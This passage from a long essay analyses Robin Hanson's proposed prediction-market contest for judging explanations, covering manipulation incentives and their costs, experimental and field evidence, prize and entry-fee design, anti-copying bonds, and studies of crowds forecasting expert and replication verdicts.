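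The theory of decision markets, in which forecasts determine what somebody does, supports the same conclusion. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who asks traders how likely each of two developers is to finish a project on time, and hires the one with the better forecast. Nobody finds out how the other would have done, so the manager can't reward forecasts about him. Suppose the forecasts are 60% for the first developer and 80% for the second, and a trader thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%. She can profit from what she knows only if the manager hires the first developer, so she has a reason to understate the second's chances. The paper proves that a payment rule can make honest forecasts strictly the best policy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. It proposes paying more for forecasts about options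 that were unlikely to be chosen. Hanson's low-priced contracts have a similar effect, since a contract bought for 1 cent pays a hundred times the stake.

This normally means that the decision-maker must sometimes carry out an option forecast to be worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. Hanson's buyer mostly avoids this problem because the buyer takes the highest-priced candidate before the random draws begin.

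## Can a submitter buy the win?

So far, every trader has cared only about what the contracts pay. A submitter also wants the prize, and the price of an entry determines how often it reaches the judge. Someone with a weak entry could therefore buy contracts on it, accepting a small loss on the bet for a better chance at Z. Hanson warned of the general problem in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides on markets that advise decision-makers, where he noted that a trader might gain more from a favourable decision than they lose on the trades.

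### What a push costs

Suppose the foundation offers a prize of $10,000 and uses Hanson's standard market maker with b = $1,000. D is a weak entry at 5 cents, and the specialist prefers it to any given rival only 25% of the time. The market maker sets its charges with a cost function,

C(x) = b ln Σ_j e^(x_j/b),

where x_j is the number of contracts on candidate j that traders hold. A trade costs the difference between C afterwards and C before. For a purchase that raises one price from p to p′, this is

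b ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p′)].

Raising D's price from 5 to 15 cents therefore costs $1,000 × ln(0.95/0.85), or $111, for 1,210 contracts. If the price stays up until the organiser reads it, the formula for the winning chance gives D an 8.6% chance instead of 2.6%, which adds $600 in expected prize money. The contracts cost 9.2 cents each on average and are worth 8.6 cents, so the submitter loses about $7 on them and gains $593 overall.

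If other traders bring the price back to 5 cents first, the contracts are worth $32 and the submitter has lost $79. The push is therefore profitable on average if the chance that they don't is above 79/(79 + 593), or about 12%.

This threshold depends mostly on how large the prize is relative to b:

| b | Cost of the push | Survival chance needed | Largest subsidy, 256 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
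| $100 | $11 | 1.3% | $555 |
| $1,000 | $111 | 12% | $5,545 |
| $10,000 | $1,112 | 60% | $55,452 |

The last column assumes all the entries are listed at equal prices from the start. An organiser can make manipulation more expensive by raising b, but making it unprofitable could require a subsidy several times the prize.

The submitter of a good entry can do the same thing for less. If the specialist preferred D to its rivals 75% of the time, the same $111 would add $1,400 in expected prize money, and the contracts would also make a profit of $147. So if all submitters had equal funds and were equally willing to risk them, the good entries would tend to win a bidding war. The danger is that a rich submitter with a weak entry could outbid them.

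### Pushes that pay for themselves

Larger pushes can be profitable even without the prize. If nobody reacts, a trader who buys D from 5 cents to just above 17 cents breaks even on the contracts alone, because the higher price makes D more likely to win. Buying it up to 99 cents costs $4,554. Both draws then almost always produce D, which wins 98.5% of the time, so the contracts are worth $7,427 on average. The trader has deliberately created the self-confirming favourite described earlier.

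The trade is also risky. If others restore the old price in time, the buyer loses $4,356. Even counting the prize, the buyer can expect to break even only if the higher price has at least a 26% chance of lasting. A jump to 99 cents is also easy to notice.

Redrawing until the two candidates differ removes this possibility. D would then have to beat a rival every time, so it could never win more than 25% of the time. The contracts would be worth at most $1,885, and the extra prize money could not cover the loss even if nobody reacted. Small pushes would still be profitable if nobody reversed them.

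Showing the judge the two highest-priced candidates would do the opposite, as Hanson feared. He thought this should be tested in theory or in the lab, and a simple calculation supports his concern. Suppose D is at 5 cents and its two rivals are at 60 and 35 cents. Buying enough of D to overtake the 35-cent rival costs about $262. Under the top-two rule, this raises D's chance of winning from zero to 25%, which is worth $2,500 in prize money. With random draws, the same purchase is worth about $1,450. The whole gain under the top-two rule also comes from the last few contracts, so a tiny opposing trade would cancel it, and everyone would want to trade last.

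### Who pushes back

The main defence is that other traders can profit by selling when a manipulator pushes the price too high. Someone who knows the specialist's taste can sell D at 15 cents, since the contract is worth 8.6 cents even if the price stays there. If she sells 1,210 contracts, which brings the price back to 5 cents, she receives $111 and expects to pay out $32. Her expected profit is the $79 that the manipulator loses.

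To collect it, she has to put up $1,099 of her own money, because she owes $1,210 if D wins anyway. A 7% return in a day is excellent, but a trader with $50 to spare would make only a few dollars. She also has to notice the jump and know enough about D to be confident that the jump is a mistake.

Other submitters have a stronger reason to act. The candidates' winning chances add up to 100%, so D's extra six percentage points come from its rivals, whose submitters together lose $600 in expected prize money. If most of that loss falls on one favourite, its submitter will probably sell D quickly. If it is spread equally over 255 entries, each submitter loses $2.35 per entry and can leave the selling to the others.

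The random reading time gives these people a chance to respond. In a 24-hour window, the push has to last about 2 hours and 50 minutes to break even. Repeating the push after each correction doesn't help much, because each new push has to last about as long.

Averaging the prices over the window, instead of taking a random reading, barely changes the effect of a small push. If D stays at 15 cents for six hours and at 5 cents for the other eighteen, its chance of winning is 4.1% with a random reading and 4.0% with an average. Averaging weakens a large push more. Six hours at 99 cents gives D a 27% chance with a random reading and 18% with an average.

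Neither measure protects the buyer's own choice, which Hanson would base on prices at the submission deadline, a time everyone knows. In the contest where A and B are at 40 cents and C is at 20, C's submitter could spend $182 just before the deadline to raise C's price to match theirs, buy slightly more to take the lead, and sell everything a second later. If nobody trades in between, the market maker refunds the full cost. This doesn't improve C's chance at the prize, but the foundation has already chosen C. A company that wants the foundation to publish its own account of a price rise might value that more than $10,000. The foundation could avoid this by choosing the candidate with the highest average price over the final window, though it would have to wait a day.

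### Manipulation in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) tested the defence in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*. Their subjects traded an asset that would be worth one of three amounts. The experimenters ruled out one wrong amount for half the traders and the other wrong amount for the rest, so the traders had enough information to work out the value together, but not individually. In some sessions, they also gave some traders a reason to want a higher price. These traders made higher offers, but the others allowed for this when deciding which trades to accept, and prices were no less accurate.

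A follow-up, *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, added observers who saw only the prices and had to forecast what the assets were worth. Some traders had preferences about these forecasts and tried to mislead the observers through prices, but the experiment found no evidence that the forecasts became less accurate.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adapts a type of model in which price-setters see the total of all orders but not who placed them, and set the price at the asset's expected value given that total. The paper adds a manipulator who has a target price and whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the price's distance from it. If everyone expects the manipulator to want a price 10 cents too high, they discount the orders accordingly, so the average target has no effect. But uncertainty about the target adds random buying and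 selling, which informed traders can profit from, so more traders pay to become informed. The price can then be more accurate on average than without the manipulator.

In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson says that a manipulator's purchase does raise the price once everyone else has decided what to do. But the possibility of such purchases attracts people who expect to win money from manipulators, and this makes prices more accurate on average across everything a manipulator might want. One reader asked how an insider with good information could move a price if a manipulator couldn't, since they look the same from outside. Hanson replied that either can move the price in an individual case. The average improvement is therefore less reassuring for a foundation that runs only one contest.

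The model also leaves out much of what makes D's push attractive. It has a single manipulator, no budget limits and no trading costs, and the asset's value doesn't depend on its price. In Hanson's contest, a push that survives raises the value of D's contract from 2.6 to 8.6 cents, so someone who sells at 15 cents expects to make 12.4 cents if others finish the correction but only 6.4 cents if they don't.

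Still, it helps in theory that everyone knows submitters want their own entries to win. According to *Conditional Markets*, a desire to move the price has no effect if other traders know how strong it is, or if they can identify the group that has it and know that this group has no useful information. Neither condition holds here, because nobody else knows how much submitters are prepared to spend, and submitters do know things about their own entries. For such cases, Hanson advises making the group's net trades visible instead of banning the group from trading. The organiser could publish every submitter's position, though a determined submitter could trade through a friend.

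### Evidence from a live market

The most direct evidence against quick correction comes from *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), which reports an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users bet mostly for reputation and for winnings they can give to charity. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned each market to have its price pushed up by 5 percentage points, pushed down by 5 points or left alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

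The effects were still visible after 60 days. Other traders reversed part of each push, fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly after that. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more activity, or a market on the same question at another site. A second experiment, in markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results.

Rasooly and Rozzi attribute the lasting effect of their trades to traders learning from prices. Someone who thought an event was 40% likely and sees the market move to 45% may decide that another trader knows something. Rasooly and Rozzi also suspect that the price changes lasted because they were small enough to look plausible. They contrast their result with an earlier study by the economist Colin Camerer, who placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them minutes before the race. The effect of his bets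 seems to have disappeared within about 20 minutes, perhaps because regular bettors already broadly agreed on what the odds should be.

Hanson's contest looks more like Manifold than a racetrack in this respect. The entries are new, no other site gives odds on them, and dividing the traders among 256 entries leaves few for each. A correction that takes a week would come too late in a one-day window. However, the contest pays real money within days, and traders who see an entry's price jump have an obvious reason to suspect its submitter, whereas traders on Manifold had no reason to expect two economists to be buying at random. An organiser could measure how well correction works by making a few random purchases during a trial contest and timing how long the effects last.

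Manipulation can also do damage without moving the price. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), subjects acting as managers made decisions using market prices. They made too little use of the information in the prices when the market had manipulators. They also chose worse policies when they suspected manipulation but there was none. A foundation that distrusts its market might ignore the highest price and wait for the official winner, which is a less reliable guide.

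### Markets whose prices drive decisions

Even traders with no interest in the prize may have reason to distort a price that drives a decision. Hanson's original 1999 proposal for decision markets was to run a separate market on what would happen under each option and cancel the bets on every option not chosen. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this gives bad incentives if the decision-maker simply takes the option with the best forecast. As *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes their result, a fully informed trader who doesn't care about the decision may still profit by causing a worse option to be chosen.

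The manager choosing between two developers had this problem, since a trader could profit by understating the prospects of the developer whose forecast the trader couldn't improve. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* calls this manipulation costless after the fact, because nobody tests the claim about the rejected option.

The remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and pay more for forecasts about the unlikely ones. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) give a short proof that the incentive for honesty fails if any option has no chance. Two experts who disagree only about an option that will never be chosen expect the same payment as each other for any given forecast, so the same forecast is best for both, and it can't be honest for both. Their rule divides the payment by the chance of choosing the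 option, so a forecast about an option with a 10% chance earns ten times the normal score if that option is chosen. On average, the forecast then counts as much as if the decision-maker always tested that option. Chen, Kash and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare evenly if any question might be marked and the unlikely ones carry more weight.

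Hanson's random draw gives some protection against a submitter buying the win. Cheap contracts already reward people for correcting mistakes about unlikely entries, and the standard market maker never lets a price reach zero, so every entry has some chance of reaching the judge. The market also doesn't cancel any bets, so a trader who pushes a good entry down by selling it still loses money if that entry wins.

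But Chen and colleagues also require that the expected payment for a forecast not depend on the final chances of choosing each option. Hanson's contracts don't meet this requirement, because a contract on D is worth more when D's price is higher at the reading, so someone with no claim to the prize could profit by buying D past 17 cents.

An exact version would need a separate forecast for every pair of entries the judge might see, with the payment for each pair divided by its chance of being drawn. With 256 entries there are 32,640 pairs. If all were equally likely, the organiser would have to multiply the payment on the one pair the judge saw by 32,640, or offer tiny rewards for each forecast. Hanson's single set of contracts is much more practical, but it doesn't guarantee honesty.

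Another approach is to ask an expert for a recommendation instead of a full set of forecasts. Chen and colleagues suggest offering her a percentage of the realised profit, which gives her a reason to recommend the best option and lets the decision-maker follow her advice every time. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), found that the payment rules that work in this setting amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Their extension to several experts rules out short-selling, because anyone who profits when the project fails has a reason to recommend a bad one. Hanson's market relies on people betting against overpriced entries, but a bet against one entry is a bet on its rivals, so nobody can use these contracts to bet that all the entries are bad.

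## What the prize and the bond buy: effort, entries and protection from copying

So far we have assumed that the entries already exist, but submitters have to write them. Hanson claimed on Overcoming Bias that a larger prize produces a better winning item. Raising the prize Z could do this by attracting more submitters or by making each of them work harder. These two effects work against each other, because each additional submitter lowers the others' chance of being paid.

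### More entries

If the quality of entries follows a bell curve, the best of 10 will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.51, and the best of 1,000 about 3.24. Adding 900 entries to 100 therefore improves the best entry less than adding 90 to 10.

Extra entries improve the best one by more if brilliant entries are more common than a bell curve implies. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, model contests in which a firm posts a problem and pays for the best solution. They use the Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail than a bell curve. Under it, each tenfold increase in entries raises the best one by about 1.8 standard deviations. They remark that a research department would rather have 100 bad ideas and one outstanding idea than 101 good ones.

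Open contests can also find people nobody would have thought to hire. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) gives the example of Florence, which in 1418 invited anyone to propose a way to build its cathedral's dome. The organisers received more than a dozen designs, deliberated for over a year, and chose the one by Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker.

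The number of entries a larger prize attracts depends on how well people can judge their own work. Suppose an entry costs $100 to write and the prize is $10,000. If nobody knows how good their entry will be, people keep entering until the average chance of winning is 1%, which means about 100 entrants. Doubling the prize doubles the number of entrants and raises the expected quality of the best entry by about 0.24 standard deviations.

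Now suppose everyone knows exactly how good their entry would be, and the best entry always wins. The weakest person who enters can win only if nobody else enters, so she enters only if the chance of that is at least 1%. With a large pool of possible entrants, an average of ln(100), or about 4.6, people enter. Doubling the prize raises that average by 0.7 but barely helps the buyer, because the best person in the pool was already willing to enter.

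Ghosh and Kleinberg (2014), in *Behavioral Mechanism Design*, study contests like this, where people choose whether to enter but not how hard to work. When everyone has the same cost of entering, the organiser does best by splitting the money equally among many winners, somewhat fewer than 100 in this example. When costs differ, a single prize still gives the best entry an expected quality of at least a third of the highest that any division of the money could achieve. This guarantee is weak, but it holds even if the organiser knows nothing about the entrants.

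### Less work in each entry

If people do choose how hard to work, rivals discourage them. The simplest model assumes that each entrant's chance of winning equals her share of all the work done. If she does x dollars' worth of work and her rivals do X in total, her expected profit is

Zx/(x + X) − x.

An extra dollar of work raises her expected prize by ZX/(x + X)², and she stops when this falls to $1. If all n entrants are alike, X is (n − 1)x, which gives

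x = Z(n − 1)/n².

With a prize of $10,000, the results are:

| Entrants | Work in each entry | Work in all entries | Expected best of n bell-curve draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,500 | $5,000 | 0.56 |
| 10 | $900 | $9,000 | 1.54 |
| 100 | $99 | $9,900 | 2.51 |
| 256 | $39 | $9,961 | 2.83 |
| 1,000 | $10 | $9,990 | 3.24 |

With 256 entrants, the foundation pays $10,000 for an explanation that took its author $39 worth of work. The losers together do another $9,922 worth of work, most of which nobody will use.

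Whether this is a bad deal depends on how much luck matters. In the version of Terwiesch and Xu's model that fits written explanations best, an entry's quality is θ times the logarithm of the work put into it, plus a random term with scale μ. The random term represents how well the idea suits the buyer's taste, which the writer can't know in advance. The simple model above is the case where θ and μ are equal.

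In that case the gain from more draws and the loss from less work almost cancel. Going from 10 entrants to 1,000 improves the best entry by only 0.1θ, while doubling the prize improves it by 0.7θ. The contest also does no better than paying one writer for $10,000 worth of work, if the foundation could check that she did it. If luck counts for twice as much as effort (μ = 2θ), going from 10 entrants to 1,000 improves the best entry by 4.7θ, and the contest easily beats the single writer. So a contest is the better choice when nobody can tell in advance which approach will work, and a contract is better when the result depends mostly on hours worked.

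The model supports Hanson's claim about Z, but with diminishing returns. Each doubling of the prize adds the same amount of quality but costs twice as much as the previous doubling. Terwiesch and Xu find that the buyer's best prize equals θ, measured in dollars. A prize of $10,000 is therefore right if doubling the work in every entry would make the best entry worth about $6,900 more to the foundation.

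They also find that a prize that grows with the winning entry's quality can do better than a fixed one. Hanson's judge says only which of two entries is better, so to use such a prize, his contest would also need the judge to assess how good the winning entry is.

Errors by the judge are a different kind of luck, because they weaken the incentive to work hard without making any entry better. Hanson's market reduces this problem if traders know the judge's tastes, because an entry that beats every rival only 51% of the time can still settle near $1. A small improvement can then be worth most of the prize.

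That has a drawback too. If everyone did the same amount of work, any one of them could take the prize by doing slightly more, so there is no level of effort at which they would all stay. *Implementing Optimal Outcomes in Social Computing* (Ghosh and Hummel, 2012) proves a related result for question-and-answer websites that reward the best answer. When people choose their effort, a site that ranks answers perfectly can never get everyone to behave as its owner would most like, but a site that makes some ranking errors may be able to. Picking a small share of the draws at random, which also prevents bad favourites from confirming their own price, would reduce the reward for a tiny lead.

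The market can also save some people from writing entries that would lose. The price of the contract on "not yet submitted" is a public estimate of how much prize money is left for newcomers. If the contract trades at 5 cents, those who have yet to enter can expect to share about $500, so a sensible writer with a mediocre idea will not enter.

### How many entrants should there be?

Economists who studied research contests in the 1990s mostly recommended limiting the number of contestants. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, found that free entry is not optimal because each researcher does less as the number of contestants grows. Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, recommended only two contestants in some cases, which is enough for competition and gives each of two equal firms a 50% chance of winning. Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of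 Research Contests*, found that in a large class of contests the buyer does best by inviting two suppliers to innovate and then bid on how much they should be paid. If one supplier is more efficient, the buyer should handicap it.

Terwiesch and Xu, by contrast, prove that free entry is always optimal when the buyer cares only about the best entry and luck matters. This holds both for contests of ideas and for problems that people solve by trial and error. In the latter, each entrant runs fewer experiments when there are more rivals, but the total number of experiments still rises. Free entry is a mistake if the buyer cares about the average entry instead.

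The best field evidence comes from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Boudreau and colleagues analysed 645 problems from contests held between 2001 and 2007. TopCoder split the entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who competed mainly against others in the same room and had 75 minutes to solve three problems. Some registrants didn't show up, so rooms working on the same problem had different numbers of competitors. This gave the researchers 9,661 comparisons between rooms, adjusted for differences in competitors' skill.

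Each extra competitor lowered the average score in a room by 4.6 points, from a typical average of about 283. The top score fell by only 0.9 points, too little to distinguish from no change. So people did worse when they had more rivals, but each extra rival also added a chance of an excellent solution.

The effect of extra competitors on the top score depended on the type of problem. About half the problems belonged to a single area, such as basic mathematics or sorting, and could be solved by a fairly standard method. On these, each extra competitor lowered the top score by 5.5 points. On problems that combined several areas, each extra competitor raised it by about 2.2 points. The difference is statistically significant and fits Terwiesch and Xu's theory, although the 2.2-point gain is less than 1% of a typical top score.

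Almost all the rooms had 15 to 20 people, so the results can't show what happens with 256. But they suggest that the foundation should open its contest to everyone if the forecast is puzzling and invite a few good writers if the explanation is routine.

The same data are weaker evidence that a larger prize makes people work harder. Only about a third of these contests offered cash, and TopCoder's executives told the researchers that performance was much the same with or without it. Competitors also cared about their public ratings, which some employers used in hiring. Ghosh and Kleinberg cite a field experiment on Google Answers, a question-and-answer service, which found that larger prizes affected how many people answered but not how good the answers were. If Hanson's contest works the same way, a larger Z improves the winning entry mainly by bringing in more people, and the gain from doubling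 the prize is a modest 0.24 standard deviations.

*When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for a short list. It starts by observing that competition on the data-science site Kaggle and the freelance marketplace Freelancer increased sharply after ChatGPT appeared. In its model, an organiser can see everyone's ability, admits only the m most able people, and announces the ability of the best person left out. Those admitted then decide how hard to work, knowing that all their rivals are strong.

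As the number of applicants grows, the expected top performance approaches m/(2m − 1) of what the ablest possible person would produce if she spent the whole value of the prize on the work, where m is the number of people shortlisted. This fraction is 2/3 for a shortlist of two, 3/5 for three, and close to 1/2 for a long one, so the expected top performance is a third higher with a shortlist of two than in an open contest. The total work done is the same for any length of shortlist, but a short one concentrates it among the people most likely to win. In simulations, most of this advantage remained even when the organiser's estimates of ability were quite noisy.

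The model behind this result assumes that performance depends only on ability and effort. This leaves out the main reason for inviting a crowd, which is the chance that the 200th applicant has the best idea. The model also assumes that the organiser can rate people before they do the work. Kaggle can use past results for this, but a foundation asking the public for explanations may not have any.

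A separate argument for small contests is that somebody has to evaluate the entries. In Hanson's contest, traders do most of that work, and their reading time becomes the scarce resource once entries take almost no effort to produce.

### Why a refundable bond won't stop a flood

The $200 bond does little to deter junk entries, because people who enter honestly and lose get it back. If the organiser holds the money for 30 days and the submitter could have earned 5% a year on it, the bond costs her 82 cents. If a language model writes the entry for $1, entering is worthwhile when the chance of winning the $10,000 prize is better than about 1 in 5,500. Adding a non-refundable $20 fee would raise that threshold to about 1 in 460.

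The bond does stop people who don't have the cash. Someone who wants to submit 1,000 entries has to put up $200,000, even though tying it up for a month costs only about $820. This is a poor way to choose between submitters because it favours a well-funded spammer over a good writer with no savings.

A flood of entries can do damage even if it fools nobody. Suppose 1,000 unread entries sit at their opening price of 0.02 cents each, or 20 cents altogether. At least one of the two draws then picks one of them 36% of the time. Both draws do so 4% of the time, in which case an unread entry wins the prize. Traders can correct this without reading the entries, by buying the serious candidates, which lowers the price of everything else. But that also lowers the price of any brilliant entry among the unread ones.

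A fee would also change how many serious people enter. In the simple model, where luck and effort count equally, each entrant's expected profit before any fee is Z/n², so people keep entering until this equals what it costs to take part:

| | Refundable bond only (82 cents) | Bond plus about $20 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 110 | 22 |
| Work in each entry | $90 | $434 |
| Time to read them all, at ten minutes each | 18 hours | under 4 hours |

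The best entry is almost equally good in both cases, differing by less than 0.04θ, and the fee cuts the traders' reading by about four fifths. But if luck counts for twice as much as effort, the same fee reduces the number of entrants from about 6,100 to about 250 and makes the best entry worse by 3.2θ. Reading 6,100 entries would take over 1,000 hours, however, so traders might never find the best one anyway.

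Terwiesch and Xu show that the best entry fee for a contest of ideas is zero when the buyer wants only the best idea. Their model assumes that reviewing entries is free and that all entrants are equally able, so many weak entries do no harm. When reading entries is expensive, a small fee makes sense, and the organiser could use the money to subsidise the traders who do the reading.

The fee should probably rise with the prize Z, because a larger prize makes it worthwhile to submit entries with a smaller chance of winning. *Optimal Price of Entry into a Competition* (2021) finds that when each prize becomes more valuable, a firm that charges people to compete raises the price and keeps the amount of entry the same. But that firm wants profit, and a foundation that wants good explanations might prefer to let in some of the extra people a larger prize attracts.

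Liu and colleagues report that many platforms already use qualifying rounds or past ratings to reduce the number of submissions. An organiser could also limit entries per person, but this only works if the organiser can stop people from opening several accounts.

### Copying

Every entry is public as soon as it arrives, so if a writer posts a good explanation early, others can borrow from it until the deadline. Posting at the last minute avoids this but gives traders little time to notice the entry. The derivative challenge is meant to make early posting safe. A commenter on Overcoming Bias noted that a similar scheme for training AI systems on human preferences doesn't need the challenge.

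Two kinds of mistake matter here, and the bond limits how often each can happen. Take a false challenge first. Suppose the tentative winner copied nothing and the checker wrongly rules against an innocent entry with probability ε. An earlier submitter who brings a challenge wins Z if the checker makes this mistake and loses B otherwise. The challenge loses money on average if εZ is less than (1 − ε)B, or

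ε < B/(B + Z).

For B = $200 and Z = $10,000 this is 1.96%. Hanson's condition, B/Z, gives 2%. The two are close whenever the bond is small compared with the prize.

That is a demanding standard for a $200 investigation into whether one essay borrows too much from another. The organiser also can't rely on the average error rate, because challengers choose their cases. If the checker is wrong 1% of the time overall but 10% of the time when two entries discuss the same evidence, a false challenge in one of those cases is worth $820 on average. To deter it, the organiser would have to raise the bond to about $1,111. The larger bond would pay for a more careful check, but it would also keep out more writers. Doubling the prize doubles the bond needed, so submitters bear part of the cost of a larger Z.

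Copying itself is even harder to deter. If a copy becomes the tentative winner and the original author challenges it, the copier loses $200 if the ruling is right and wins $10,000 if it is wrong. Copying therefore pays unless the checker catches at least 98% of copies. With a 90% detection rate, the copier still expects to make $820 each time. The original author expects $8,980, so the rule does protect most of the author's reward.

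TopCoder has a similar rule with much less money at stake. After the programming phase, competitors have 15 minutes to read the code of others in their room and submit tests they think will break it. A successful challenger gains 50 points and the target loses all their points for that problem, while a failed challenge loses the challenger 25 points. Ignoring the benefit of knocking out a rival, a challenge is worthwhile only if it has at least a one in three chance of success. In Hanson's contest a 2% chance is enough, because the challenger can win fifty times what she risks.

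Bets make false challenges more attractive. If the challenger holds N contracts on her own entry, a successful challenge also makes each of them pay $1, so the error rate has to be below

B/(B + Z + N).

With 10,000 contracts, this is just under 1%.

If trading stays open after the judge's verdict, she can buy these contracts when they are almost worthless. Suppose her entry has fallen to 0.1 cents, the chance of a mistaken ruling is 1.8%, and the market maker's liquidity setting is b = $1,000. The challenge alone loses $16 on average. But if she first buys contracts on her entry until the price reaches 1.8 cents, and then announces the challenge, the bets earn $35 on average and the whole plan makes $19. These bets lower the highest error rate at which a challenge is unprofitable from 1.96% to about 1.66%, or to about 0.9% if b = $10,000. A deeper market protects the contest from price manipulation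 but makes it more vulnerable to false challenges. Closing the market between the verdict and the last date for challenges would prevent these purchases, but not the effect of contracts she already holds.

AI makes this worse because it can write entries with little effort. Somebody could submit hundreds of sketches on the first day, covering every explanation anyone is likely to think of, and then challenge whichever later entry wins. The sketches don't have to be good, as long as one looks similar enough to the winner that the checker has a 1 in 50 chance of being fooled.

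It isn't obvious that organisers should stop all borrowing. Open posting may discourage people who see that someone is ahead of them, and a strict rule against copying stops them from improving on the leader's work. A looser rule would allow improvements, but then the person who had the original idea may get nothing.

A simple alternative is to keep entries secret until the deadline, publish them all at once, and give traders a week to read them. Nobody could then copy a rival's entry from the contest page, so the organiser could perhaps drop derivative challenges, or keep them only for leaks. Listing all the entries together would also avoid having to price newcomers, which could otherwise add thousands of dollars to the subsidy. But the foundation would have to wait a week for a usable price, and writers couldn't see whether the field was already too strong to be worth joining.

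## Evidence that crowds can predict a costly judgement

Nobody seems to have run Hanson's full procedure, but researchers have tested its assumption that people who can look at the entries cheaply can predict an expensive judge's verdict. Crowds are moderately good at this, though their time sometimes costs more than the judge's.

### Predicting a panel of experts

In the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels grade the work of university departments, and the grades help determine funding. Estimates of the 2014 round's cost range from almost £60 million to nearly £250 million. Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran a prediction market on the results for 33 chemistry departments (*Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, 2015). They invited PhD students and researchers from every chemistry department in the country, and 16 people took part. Each had £30 to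 bet over two weeks on which of eight ranges a department's average score would fall into. Hanson's standard market maker set the prices.

The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.71. The traders' clear favourite, Cambridge, came first, so a buyer who followed Hanson's advice would have found the best department.

However, more than half of the departments had four traders or fewer, and two had none. Because all eight ranges started at the same price, every department opened with a predicted score of 2.75, and more than half finished within 0.1 of that. One of these was Liverpool, which came second in the REF but was around 15th according to the prices. A good entry that few traders look at could also stay near its opening price.

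The traders may also have relied heavily on reputation. Scores from the previous national assessment, in 2008, predicted the 2014 results about as well as the market did. They correlated more strongly than the market's predictions with the new scores (0.84) and slightly less strongly with the new rankings (0.79 against 0.83). The foundation's entries would be new, so traders would have no comparable earlier scores to use.

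*Can prediction markets be used to help assess research quality?* (Thomson, 2022) reports a harder test, on individual pieces of research. Academics at three universities traded on how 170 outputs from their own departments would score. The researchers had no access to the final REF scores for individual outputs, so they compared the prices with the verdicts of mock panels that the departments had set up to prepare for the REF. The correlation was 0.48, and markets with more traders tended to be more accurate.

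The typical participant spent 1 hour 50 minutes on the task, or about 50 minutes of staff time per paper. Some university representatives doubted that this was an efficient use of time. At 50 minutes each, 256 entries would take more than 200 hours, about five times as long as reading each entry once for ten minutes. Thomson suggests using the market only for the difficult cases. A machine-learning model would first accept the papers that score very high and reject those that score very low. Traders would then assess the rest, and a panel would read only the papers on which the traders and the model disagreed.

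### Predicting one researcher

The foundation's traders would have to predict the judgement of one specialist, whose tastes may be odd in ways that a panel would average out. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) describes a small experiment in predicting one person's judgement. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in non-fiction books. She took ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution, and 19 forecasters predicted how accurate she would think each one was after about 45 minutes of research. She spent six hours researching eight of the claims, chosen at random. The forecasters didn't know which claims she would examine, so they had a reason to work on all of them.

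Their average forecast scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own initial guesses, after three minutes on each claim, scored about as badly as giving a 5% chance to something that then happens. Forecasts from a second group, recruited through a website for paid online tasks, scored about as badly as his. This group put in less effort and didn't know who the judge would be, which may explain much of the difference between the two groups.

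Getting a forecast from the 19 people cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. Per dollar, they supplied a little over 70% as much information as she did. The organisers weren't trying to keep costs down, and most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each question, so a smaller group might have supplied more information per dollar. The cost still matters to the foundation, because a market saves money only if the traders' time costs less than the comparisons it replaces.

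The forecasters may also look better than they were, because Van Nostrand read the evidence they had collected, with their opinions removed, before judging. This saved her time but could have moved her verdicts towards their predictions. Hanson's specialist would face the same problem if she read the traders' comments.

### Predicting replications

The larger experiments concern replications, in which researchers repeat a published study to see whether the result holds up. A replication is an experiment rather than a person's opinion, so it tests Hanson's assumption less directly. But it is also an expensive check whose outcome depends partly on luck, and many people can guess that outcome by reading the original paper.

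Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran markets on whether 44 psychology studies would replicate. The first round had 47 active traders and the second had 45, each with $100 to trade, or a little over $200 per study. Other researchers finished 41 of the replications. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 29 of the 41, or 71%.

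That result is less impressive than it sounds, because only 16 of the 41 studies replicated and predicting failure every time would have been right 61% of the time. The average price was 55 cents, so the traders were too optimistic. Still, studies with higher prices replicated more often, and for a buyer choosing between candidates, the order of the prices matters more than their level.

Later markets have had mixed results. According to Times Higher Education's *Betting scientists correctly predict reproducibility of papers*, bets by 206 researchers correctly predicted the outcomes of 18 of 21 replications. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between prices and outcomes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69. They call this suggestive evidence and conclude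 that running a replication is much more informative than predicting one.

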